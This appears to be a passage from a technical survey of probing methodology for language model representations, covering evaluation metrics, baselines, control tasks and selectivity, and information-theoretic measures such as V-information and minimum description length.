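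$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The useless superlative detector gets 0.49. Li and Subramani found that comparatives, superlatives and uncommon verb forms were among the categories their probes most often got wrong, so this equal weighting matters for real data. However, macro-F1 can be too sensitive to rare labels. If the test set contains five superlatives, one lucky guess raises recall for that label by 20 points.

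AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks examples, so it needs no threshold and does not change with the proportion of positives. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still classify examples badly. On a new topic, a truth probe could rank every true statement above every false one and still classify every statement as false, because its threshold was set on the old topic. And when positives are rare, most of the examples flagged by a probe with a high AUROC can be false alarms. If 10 texts in 1,000 are deceptive, and the probe detects 9 of them while flagging 5 percent of the honest ones, it raises about 50 false alarms for 9 correct detections.

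For numerical targets such as latitude, the usual measure is explained variance:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A score of 1 is perfect, always guessing the test set's average $\bar{y}$ gives 0, and a probe that does worse than that on held-out data gets a negative score. Because the denominator is the spread of the test data, the same error in kilometres gives a much higher $R^2$ for cities around the world than for cities in France. A probe that only gets a city's continent right could score high on the worldwide set.

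### Baselines

The easiest baseline to beat is always guessing the most common class. In Li and Subramani's English data, 49.5 percent of the words are nouns, so always answering "noun" would be right about half the time in choosing between nouns, verbs and adjectives.

For word-level labels, a better baseline gives each word the label it had most often in the training data. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that this baseline got 89.9 percent of part-of-speech tags right in Wall Street Journal text, with 45 possible tags. A probe with 93 percent accuracy on such a task would therefore beat the baseline by only about three points. A probe trained on the starting vectors is a similar baseline, but it can also generalise from one word to similar ones. Only the gain over this probe can be credited to context.

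The text itself may contain shortcuts that have nothing to do with the model. To check for them, the researcher trains a classifier on simple features of the text, without any activations. Acharya and colleagues used features such as a word's length and the set of letters in it, and compared their probes with the best such classifier. This changed one of their conclusions. In a sentence such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", the final token had seemed to retain information about the quoted word's last letter when they compared the probe with a majority-class baseline, but the retained signal was −0.01, effectively zero, when they compared it with the text-only classifier.

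*Represented but misread* includes a different check, which reruns the whole procedure with shuffled labels. If the score does not then fall to chance, the pipeline has a leak.

### Untrained networks

Another way to set a baseline is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. Zhang and Bowman showed that this baseline can be high.

Zhang and Bowman compared LSTMs, networks that process words in order, after training on different tasks such as translation and language modelling. They also included an untrained LSTM. The probes were MLPs with 1,000 hidden units, and the training set contained about 40,000 sentences. Zhang and Bowman then repeated the experiment with 10 percent and 1 percent of those sentences. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy for the better of each network's two layers and uses the largest language model.

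| Source of the prediction | All training data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Untrained network | 93.8% | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Starting vectors of the untrained network | 90.2% | 88.3% | 79.5% |
| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the language model. With roughly 400 sentences, it fell 20 points behind and did worse than looking up each word's most frequent tag. Its hidden layers also did worse than its random starting vectors. On a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories, reducing the data also widened the gap between the two networks, from 8 points to 22.

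Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that random weights mix information about the words together without destroying it, so a probe with enough examples can identify nearby words and memorise the tags that go with each combination. They tested this by training classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the untrained network beat every trained one. The language model's advantage in tagging must therefore come from arranging the information in a way that makes grammatical categories easier to learn, since it preserves the identities of neighbouring words less well than the untrained network does. This is a stronger result than the 96.9 percent alone. Description length measures how much a probe depends on training data as a single number.

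Untrained transformers also score above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead fish. It proposes a formal test. The researcher draws $B$ sets of random weights, trains a probe on each resulting network, and calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks scoring at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

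With twenty random networks, the test can give a p-value below 0.05. In a comparison with 100 random versions of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions at any layer. For part-of-speech tags, the test could distinguish the two only at the middle layers.

The other layers do contain information about tags, but much of it is already in the starting vectors and is still there after random layers, so the comparison measures what training has added. For the same reason, it matters which weights the researcher randomises. In a test on place names, *Dead Salmons* kept the trained starting vectors of the small model Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them. The starting vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 for latitude and longitude. This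 fell to about 0.38 after the random layers, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. Most of the geographic information that a probe finds in this model is therefore already in the starting vectors. A comparison with a fully random network would not have shown this, because that network's starting vectors would contain no geographic information either.

### How much of a difference is noise

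If a probe is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent test items, an approximate 95 percent interval for its accuracy is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A probe that scores 90 percent on 1,000 items has a 95 percent confidence interval of 88.1 to 91.9 percent, assuming the items are independent. Words from the same sentence are not independent, since one odd sentence can produce several errors. If the 1,000 words come from 50 sentences, the true interval may be a good deal wider. One remedy is the bootstrap, which draws as many sentences as the test set contains, at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of those scores gives the interval.

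A one-point gap between two layers is smaller than this margin but may still be statistically significant, because both probes labelled the same items. McNemar's test compares the probes using only the items that exactly one of them got right. It needs only each probe's answers to the individual items. Suppose layer 6 gets 910 of 1,000 items right and layer 7 gets 900. If layer 6 alone is right on 15 items and layer 7 alone on 5, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. If those counts are 55 and 45, the figure is 37 percent.

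Many published layer curves are flat enough for this to matter. Li and Subramani's linear probes predicted English inflection from Llama-3-8B with 97.1, 97.4 and 97.6 percent accuracy at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth, so the last two results differ by two words in a thousand.

Testing many layers also increases the chance of false positives. At the 5 percent level, 32 tests will produce an average of 1.6 false positives if there are no real effects. Acharya and colleagues used Holm's correction to account for testing multiple tasks. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

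### A checklist for reporting a probe

- State the model, the token position, the layer and exactly which vector the probe used.
- Give the type of probe, its number of parameters, the loss and the penalty.
- Say how many training examples there were and how the split grouped them.
- List everything the development data decided, including the layer, and confirm that the test set played no part in those choices.
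- Show scores for all layers, with intervals, and use a paired test before ranking two of them.
- Put the majority class, a text-only classifier and an untrained network next to the main score. For word-level labels, add the most frequent label per word and a probe on the starting vectors.
- Say whether the claim is that the property is decodable or that the model uses it.

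## Control tasks and selectivity

The linear probe and the 1,000-unit MLP probe tagged ELMo's activations almost equally well, but they may have done so in different ways. A flexible enough probe can memorise a label for every word, even if the labels have nothing to do with language. Held-out sentences don't reveal this because they mostly reuse words from the training data. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise.

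### A random tag for every word type

Building a control task for part-of-speech tagging takes two steps. The researcher draws one tag at random for each word type in the vocabulary. They then relabel the whole corpus, giving every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for its type and ignoring the rest of the sentence. The training, development and test sets all use the same list of tags. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies this recipe to MasakhaPOS, a tagged dataset of African languages. With invented control tags, two familiar sentences might look like this:

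| Word | Real tag in "The old man the boats" | Real tag in "The old man slept" | Control tag in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | adverb |
| old | adjective | adjective | plural noun |
| man | verb | noun | preposition |
| boats | noun | – | determiner |
| slept | – | verb | adjective |

Hewitt and Liang drew each tag with the frequency it has in real text, so that guessing would be about equally easy in both tasks. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same activations twice, once with the real tags and once with the control tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

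$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A control task must give every occurrence of a word the same tag. If each occurrence had its own random tag, the training data would not help predict the tags of held-out tokens, and every probe would score at chance whatever its capacity. With one tag per word, a probe that has learned to tag "man" as a "preposition" will be right whenever "man" appears again. Because each word's tag is chosen at random and never changes with context, neither grammar nor context helps the probe predict it. The probe has to identify each word from its activation and store a separate answer for it.

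This also sets a ceiling on control accuracy. A probe can't have memorised the tag of a word that was missing from its training data, so it has to guess. If $s$ is the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in the training data, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing on the rest, then

$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1-s)\,c$$

If 96 percent of the test tokens are words seen in training and guesses on the rest are right 13 percent of the time, control accuracy can reach at most 96.5 percent. A test set with more unseen words would lower control accuracy and raise selectivity without any change in the probe, so selectivities from different corpora are hard to compare.

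### Random attachments for dependency edges

Finding the word that each word depends on needs a different control, because the possible answers are positions in the sentence. A rule such as "always attach to word 9" fails in a five-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word type a rule that works at any sentence length, which was to attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

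In "The old man the boats", the real answer for "boats" is "man". If the control rule for "boats" happens to be "attach to the first word", the answer becomes "The", and in any other sentence that contains "boats" the answer is that sentence's first word. The probe again has to memorise a rule for each word type, but it must also locate the first and last words, so the activations need to carry some information about position.

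The control task for dependency edges has only three rules, so a probe that guesses on an unfamiliar word is right a third of the time, and it has less to memorise about each familiar word. Selectivity for dependency edges therefore can't be compared directly with selectivity for part-of-speech tags.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's first-layer activations for 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. In the table, the linear probe predicts tags, and the bilinear probe is its equivalent for dependency edges.

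| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Edges: real | Edges: control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The running text of the paper has 16.7 as the bilinear probe's selectivity, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

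The MLP with one hidden layer learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones. It beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so the extra capacity helped almost entirely with memorisation. On dependency edges, it did slightly better with random attachments than with real syntax.

The linear probe's accuracy of 71.2 percent is also high for a task with no pattern to find. This is probably because a few hundred common words make up much of any text, so a probe can get most tokens right by memorising only those words.

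### Making a probe more selective

A researcher who wants a flexible probe can try to limit its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang found three limits that helped:

- **Smaller hidden layers.** Cutting the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its control accuracy on tags from 92.8 to 80.6 percent and its real accuracy only from 97.3 to 97.2. Selectivity rose to 16.6. Squeezing the linear probe's weights through 10 dimensions raised its selectivity to 33.0.
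- **Less training data.** This worked for tags, presumably because a probe can learn a general rule from a few hundred sentences but has to see each word to memorise its random tag. For dependency edges, it cost too much real accuracy.
- **Weight decay**, the penalty on large weights. A setting of 0.1 raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity on dependency edges from −0.7 to 6.2, while its real accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5 percent.

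Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way of regularizing probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 but lowered the one-layer MLP's selectivity on tags from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early made little difference for tags, but it helped the MLPs on dependency edges.

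A probe that memorises words still labels them correctly in new sentences, so it isn't overfitting in the usual sense. Remedies that close the gap between training and test accuracy may therefore not reduce memorisation, and a good development score doesn't reveal it. Even the limits that worked did so only over a narrow range of settings. Hewitt and Liang picked those settings by hand on the same development data that they reported, so the improved figures may be slightly inflated.

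The most selective probes were linear or bilinear throughout, but they were not always the most accurate. The two-layer MLP, after tuning for selectivity, still found 92.8 percent of dependency edges, compared with 91.0 percent for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo encodes some information about syntax trees that a bilinear function cannot extract, and that an MLP is sometimes the better choice.

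### Comparing layers

Earlier studies found that ELMo's first layer was better for tagging than its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison and also measured selectivity. They included an untrained network, which passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an LSTM with random weights.

| Activations | Linear probe: real tags | Selectivity | MLP probe: real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
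| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Probe accuracy is higher on layer 1, but selectivity is higher on layer 2. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 points on control tags. Hewitt and Liang explain that probes use word identity as a clue to the tag, and that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 because it is closer to the word vectors. The higher accuracy on layer 1 might then reflect better access to the word itself rather than a better representation of its part of speech.

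The untrained network is a clearer example. With the MLP probe, it scores 0.1 points above layer 2 on part-of-speech tagging, but the probe can also memorise far more from it, getting 95.5 percent of the random tags right compared with 88.2 percent on layer 2. The probe has less word identity to rely on in layer 2, so it must be using other information to reach nearly the same part-of-speech accuracy. Someone who looked only at that accuracy might miss this and conclude that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech.

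This argument is a good reason not to rank the two layers on a gap of 0.6 points. It doesn't establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, because layer 2's lead in selectivity comes entirely from lower accuracy on the control task. The pattern is also not consistent across all probes, although Hewitt and Liang describe it that way. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 than on layer 2 (6.7 against 6.2) and five points more accurate.

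### What high and low selectivity leave open

Selectivity compares two separate training runs. A control accuracy of 92.8 percent shows that an MLP probe can memorise most of the vocabulary when there is nothing else to learn. When the probe trains on real tags, it may find a general rule easier to learn, and may hardly memorise at all. The small gap between seen and unseen words in the Czech translation system, described earlier, comes from a different model, but it suggests that a probe can memorise much less than its capacity allows.

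Barez and colleagues say that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe exploited spurious features, and that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property. The second claim is less cautious, and the untrained LSTM is a counterexample to it if "encode" means anything more than storing word vectors. The LSTM's random layers had learned nothing from context, yet the linear probe's selectivity was 20.6. Trained word vectors put similar words close together, so a probe can extend a real tag from one noun to its neighbours, which is impossible with random tags. High selectivity therefore rules out pure memorising of a word list, but the probe may still ignore context completely.

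Selectivity also depends heavily on the property being probed. A word's lexeme, or dictionary form, is almost completely determined by the word type, so predicting it is nearly a control task itself, since both amount to learning one answer per type. We should therefore expect low selectivity for lexemes and other facts about surface form, even if the model represents them perfectly. Li and Subramani found that selectivity for lexemes was close to zero at all depths, even in early layers where their linear probes identified 80 to 100 percent of lexemes. They read this as a sign that surface correlations drive the high accuracy, though they acknowledge that the lexeme task has far more classes than the inflection task they compared it with.

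Properties that depend mostly on context can have the opposite problem. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) probed 19 snapshots from the training of two Pythia models. Selectivity was negative at every snapshot for two syntactic properties, the distance between a word and the word it depends on and the word's depth in the syntax tree. They attribute this to the linear probes reading word identity, and with it the random labels, more easily than the real labels. But selectivity rose steadily during training, so the models were making these properties easier to decode all along. The negative values show that syntax was harder to decode than word identity, but they are not evidence that the models lacked syntactic information.

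### Should memorising count against a probe?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probing needs controls but rejected control tasks. They pointed out that fixing one label per word type removes all ambiguity. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best possible solution is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Such a table is right for every word seen in training, so the task doesn't much resemble language.

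They also objected that choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They saw no reason to penalise memorising, because it is a large part of knowing a language, most obviously in learning words.

Control tasks are artificial, as critics say, because they isolate memorising by leaving the probe nothing else to learn. The complaint that selectivity punishes memory confuses the language model's memory with the probe's. Researchers want to find what a language model has learned about English from billions of words, such as that "boats" is a noun, but a probe that has learned this from a treebank reveals only the treebank's annotations. Hewitt and Liang also wanted high accuracy on the real task, not just high selectivity.

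The two sides interpreted the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang trained ten MLP probes and ten linear ones and compared their errors. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives, as in "rental equipment", where the treebank labels "rental" an adjective. But they often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Dataproducts", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLPs were combining a sign of plurality with a sign of being a name to produce a distinction that ELMo itself may not make. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLPs made fewer mistakes overall, so anyone worried about misreading the activations should want a stronger probe.

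Neither reading is conclusive, because nobody checked whether ELMo treats "Dataproducts" as plural. The underlying disagreement is about whether a probe should measure how much information an activation holds or how accessible that information is. The two approaches may differ little in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports that selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' information-theoretic alternative have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy.

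### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang described control tasks as tasks that only the probe can learn. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case that does not fit this description well. They replaced the usual classifier with a learned prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text. Training adjusts the prefix, but not GPT-2's weights, so that the model predicts the correct tag as the next token. They compared this method with two ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

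| Probe | Trained: real tags | Trained: control tags | Selectivity | Random weights: real tags | Random weights: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the random network, prompting barely beat the 12.6 percent from always choosing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9 percent. Prompting learns the least on its own by this test, even though it is the least selective of the three on the control task.

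Li and colleagues resolved the contradiction by running the control task on the random network too. Control accuracy fell for every method, from 69.6 to 45.7 percent for the MLP and from 74.5 to 7.7 percent for prompting. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

This correction to the slogan is fair, but it weakens the method less, because Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relied on control accuracy varying with the activations. In their experiment, the untrained network made memorising *easier*. The two results may be opposite because their network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2.

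It is also doubtful that prompting learns little on its own. A prefix changes activations throughout the model, so it can use the trained network's abilities on any task, including predicting random tags. A random network has no such abilities. Li and colleagues noted that prompting can't simply be a weaker probe, since it was the most accurate of the three on the trained model, and they left the reason open. Comparing the selectivity of probes therefore requires using the same activations, and comparing layers requires using the same probe.

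### Running the control fairly

Studies differ in how long they train the probe on control labels. Hewitt and Liang trained each probe until its own development loss stopped improving. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, instead stopped the control run after the same number of updates as the real one. Their MLP probe on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, scored 96 percent on real tags and 63 percent on control tags, for a selectivity of 33 points.

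That is far more selective than Hewitt and Liang's MLPs, but part of the difference may come from the stopping rule. Random labels probably take longer to learn, so an equal training budget stops the probe before it has finished memorising them. This rule is defensible because it measures what the probe could have memorised in the training it actually received. But the two rules measure different things, so a paper should state which one it used.

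The split matters even more, because if no word type occurs in both the training and test sets, memorised labels are useless and control accuracy falls to chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, therefore skips control tasks and relies on the split and a linear probe to prevent memorising. This choice seems right. Using control tasks with such a split produces results that are easy to misread. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also trained probes to predict how common a sequence of words is, keeping the sequences in the test set out of training. The control probes' $R^2$ was negative throughout, so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

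### Controls for other kinds of data

In many probing tasks, no word types recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses a control task that gives each question in a benchmark one fixed random answer from A to D. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the model's processing and below 10 at another. But if each question supplies only one example, no probe can predict the random answer to a held-out question better than chance. Control accuracy should then be around 25 percent, which makes selectivity the same as accuracy above chance.

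The same applies to shuffled labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed for the coordinates and populations of cities and countries. Its controls randomly permuted the correct answers, with results averaged over ten permutations. When the task was to decide whether two countries share a border, the controls scored between 49 and 52 percent, about the same as guessing. Shuffling is still a useful check for leaks, but it does not measure how much the probe can memorise.

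For numerical answers, where there is no accuracy to subtract, they defined an error reduction:

$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

A value of 0 means that the probe did no better than with shuffled answers, and 1 means that it made no errors. An MLP probe on the larger version of BERT scored 0.585 for city coordinates, so its average error in kilometres was 41.5 percent of the control's. The ratio can mislead when the control's error is unusually high. For country populations, this gave the linear probe on GPT-2 the best error reduction of any model (0.372), even though its own error was the largest. Reporting both errors alongside the ratio would prevent this.

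A more useful variation builds the control around the shortcut that a researcher suspects. For the task of predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues assigned random labels based on the last word before the verb. They also calculated that a classifier using only that word could reach 84.7 percent accuracy on the real labels, compared with 66.9 percent for always choosing the more common form. A probe could therefore score well on this task without tracking the subject.

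Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did something similar for position. They had a model write out its reasoning on a question and saved the activation at each token. They then copied each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer came out right. A linear probe had to predict this outcome from the activation. Earlier tokens succeed more often than later ones, so a probe might do well merely by working out how far into the reasoning a token is. They used two controls:

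- The **origin control** gives all activations at the same position one random label. It measures how well the probe can recover position, just as Hewitt and Liang's control measures how well it can recover the word.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so the control measures how much position could contribute to the real task.

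The origin and within-position controls can give very different results. On a task that involves tracking three shuffled objects, the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.802. The origin control reached 0.711, leaving a selectivity of 0.091, which would normally cast doubt on the probe. But the within-position control reached only 0.532, because the probe could read position but position was nearly useless for predicting the real labels. Across 25 tasks, the real probes averaged 0.796 for Qwen and 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the within-position control averaged 0.532 and 0.552.

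The within-position design addresses much of the objection that selectivity measures capacity and not use, and it would also work for tagging. A researcher would shuffle the real tags among the occurrences of each word, so that "man" is a verb as often as before but the sentence no longer determines which occurrences are verbs. A probe could then do no better than give each word its most frequent tag, which Zhang and Bowman found to be right 89.9 percent of the time in Wall Street Journal text. Against that baseline, the linear probe on ELMo's first layer would have a margin of about 7 points instead of 26, and those 7 points would be the part that requires context.

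## Measuring how easily a property can be extracted

The dispute over control tasks is partly about whether a probe should measure how much information an activation holds. Pimentel and colleagues argued that it should, then proved that researchers can learn almost nothing about the model from such a measurement. That conclusion doesn't apply to measures of how easily the information can be extracted.

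### Why a perfect probe only measures the sentence

Let $T$ be the label and $R$ the activation. The information that one carries about the other is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe $q$ gives an estimate, its average cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$. On average this is too high, by an amount that grows as the probe's probabilities depart from the true ones. It follows that

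$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound, so a researcher who wants to know how much information there is should use the best probe they can train, however complex.

The trouble comes from the data processing inequality. Suppose that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences. This is a mild assumption, since there are far more possible vectors than sentences (ignoring rounding). Some function could then, in principle, recover the sentence $S$ from its activations. Processing can't add information, so

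$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The quantities at the two ends are equal, so those in between must be equal too. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. So do the activations of a network with random weights, as long as it gives different sentences different activations.

Pimentel and colleagues likewise assume that a single token's BERT vector identifies its whole sentence. This assumption fails in GPT-type models, where "man" has the same activation in "The old man the boats" and "The old man slept". In those models, it still makes sense to ask how much information there is at a token.

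### Gains over context-free vectors

Pimentel and colleagues replaced control tasks with control functions, which remove something from the activation and leave the labels alone. Theirs work out which word the activation belongs to and return a context-free vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in doing so:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

They estimated it for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with random settings and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table compares BERT with fastText, a set of context-free word vectors, in bits per label.

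| Task | $H(T)$ | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean parts of speech | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Turkish parts of speech | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| English dependency labels | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Turkish dependency labels | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, such as "subject" or "object", it did better in all eleven, by at most 12 percent of $H(T)$.

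The true gain can't be negative, so the negative figure for Turkish reflects a failure of the probes. With 37,769 training tokens, they could not learn to extract from BERT the information that fastText provides directly. The experiment therefore measured how hard the information was to extract, although it was meant to measure how much there was. Pimentel and colleagues recognised this and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. They also noted that with perfect probes the gain would only show how much a word's context reveals about its tag, which is a property of the language, not of BERT.

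### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had just proposed such a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in code. To someone with unlimited computing power, the encrypted text holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text. For anyone else, decryption makes more information available.

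They therefore restrict the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss that a probe in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without seeing the activation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, a layer can increase $\mathcal{V}$-information by rearranging its input, so the data processing inequality no longer applies. For linear probes, subtracting the probe's held-out loss from the loss of guessing by label frequency already gives an estimate of $\mathcal{V}$-information.

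Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied to Pimentel and colleagues in these terms, concluding that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They also fixed a flaw in the usual comparison with word vectors. An activation might mark "man" as a verb in "The old man the boats" but encode nothing about words with their usual tags. In that comparison, it would score far below plain word vectors because unusual tags are rare, even though it holds the information that word vectors lack.

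Their remedy is to give both probes the baseline $B$. One probe receives $B$ joined to the activation, the other receives $B$ joined to zeros, and the difference in their performance measures what the activation adds. On ELMo, ordinary subtraction of the baseline's score gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the gap between the layers therefore came from layer 2 losing information that was already in the word vectors. This partly supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1 did better at tagging because word identity is easier to read there. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information absent from the word vectors also lasted into deeper layers than ordinary subtraction suggested.

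### Description length

Usable information depends on how well the best predictor in a family performs, and it ignores how many examples are needed to find that predictor. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) takes that number into account. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible.

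Without a probe, the sender can use a uniform code, which takes $n \log_2 K$ bits for $n$ labels from $K$ classes, or about 4,087 bits for 1,000 labels from 17 tags. If the sender and receiver had the same trained probe, each label would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the cross-entropy loss in base 2, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives to the correct label.

Bob doesn't have the probe, though. The online code gets round this by having both of them train it as they go. Alice sends a small first block with the uniform code. They each train the same probe on that block, from the same random seed, and she uses it to encode the next block. Then they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

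$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \sum_{j \in B_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

Here $B_1, \ldots, B_S$ are the blocks and $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first one. The probe $q_{s-1}$, trained on every block before $B_s$, predicts the label $y_j$ from the activation $h_j$.

Suppose that probes on two layers, A and B, are equally accurate after training on all 1,000 examples, but the probe on A learns faster. With four blocks and invented losses, the bill might look like this:

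| Labels sent | Examples already seen | A: bits per label | A: total | B: bits per label | B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 0 | 4.09 | 511 | 4.09 | 511 |
| 126–250 | 125 | 0.8 | 100 | 2.4 | 300 |
| 251–500 | 250 | 0.5 | 125 | 1.2 | 300 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | 0.4 | 200 |
| All | | | 936 | | 1,311 |

Accuracy would not distinguish the layers, but encoding the labels takes 375 more bits with B than with A. Voita and Titov attribute part of such a total to the probe itself. If each fully trained probe could encode all 1,000 labels in 300 bits, the remaining 636 bits for A and 1,011 for B are needed because that probe was not available from the start.

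They also tested a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior, a probability distribution over weights. The further the trained probe departs from this prior, the more bits it takes to send the weights. Weights that don't need to be precise take fewer bits.

### Real tags and random tags in bits

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table shows the online code lengths in thousands of bits.

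| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: control tags | Bits: real tags | Bits: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted random control tags more accurately than real ones. Voita and Titov call accuracy misleading here, but the random tags were easier to predict because they depend only on the word, which the word vector identifies, while some real tags depend on context that layer 0 doesn't have. The random tags still took 75 percent more bits to encode, presumably because the probe has to learn them one word at a time. With the variational code, the probe for random tags was also larger. At layer 1, training pruned its two hidden layers to 272 and 260 units, compared with 55 and 35 for real tags.

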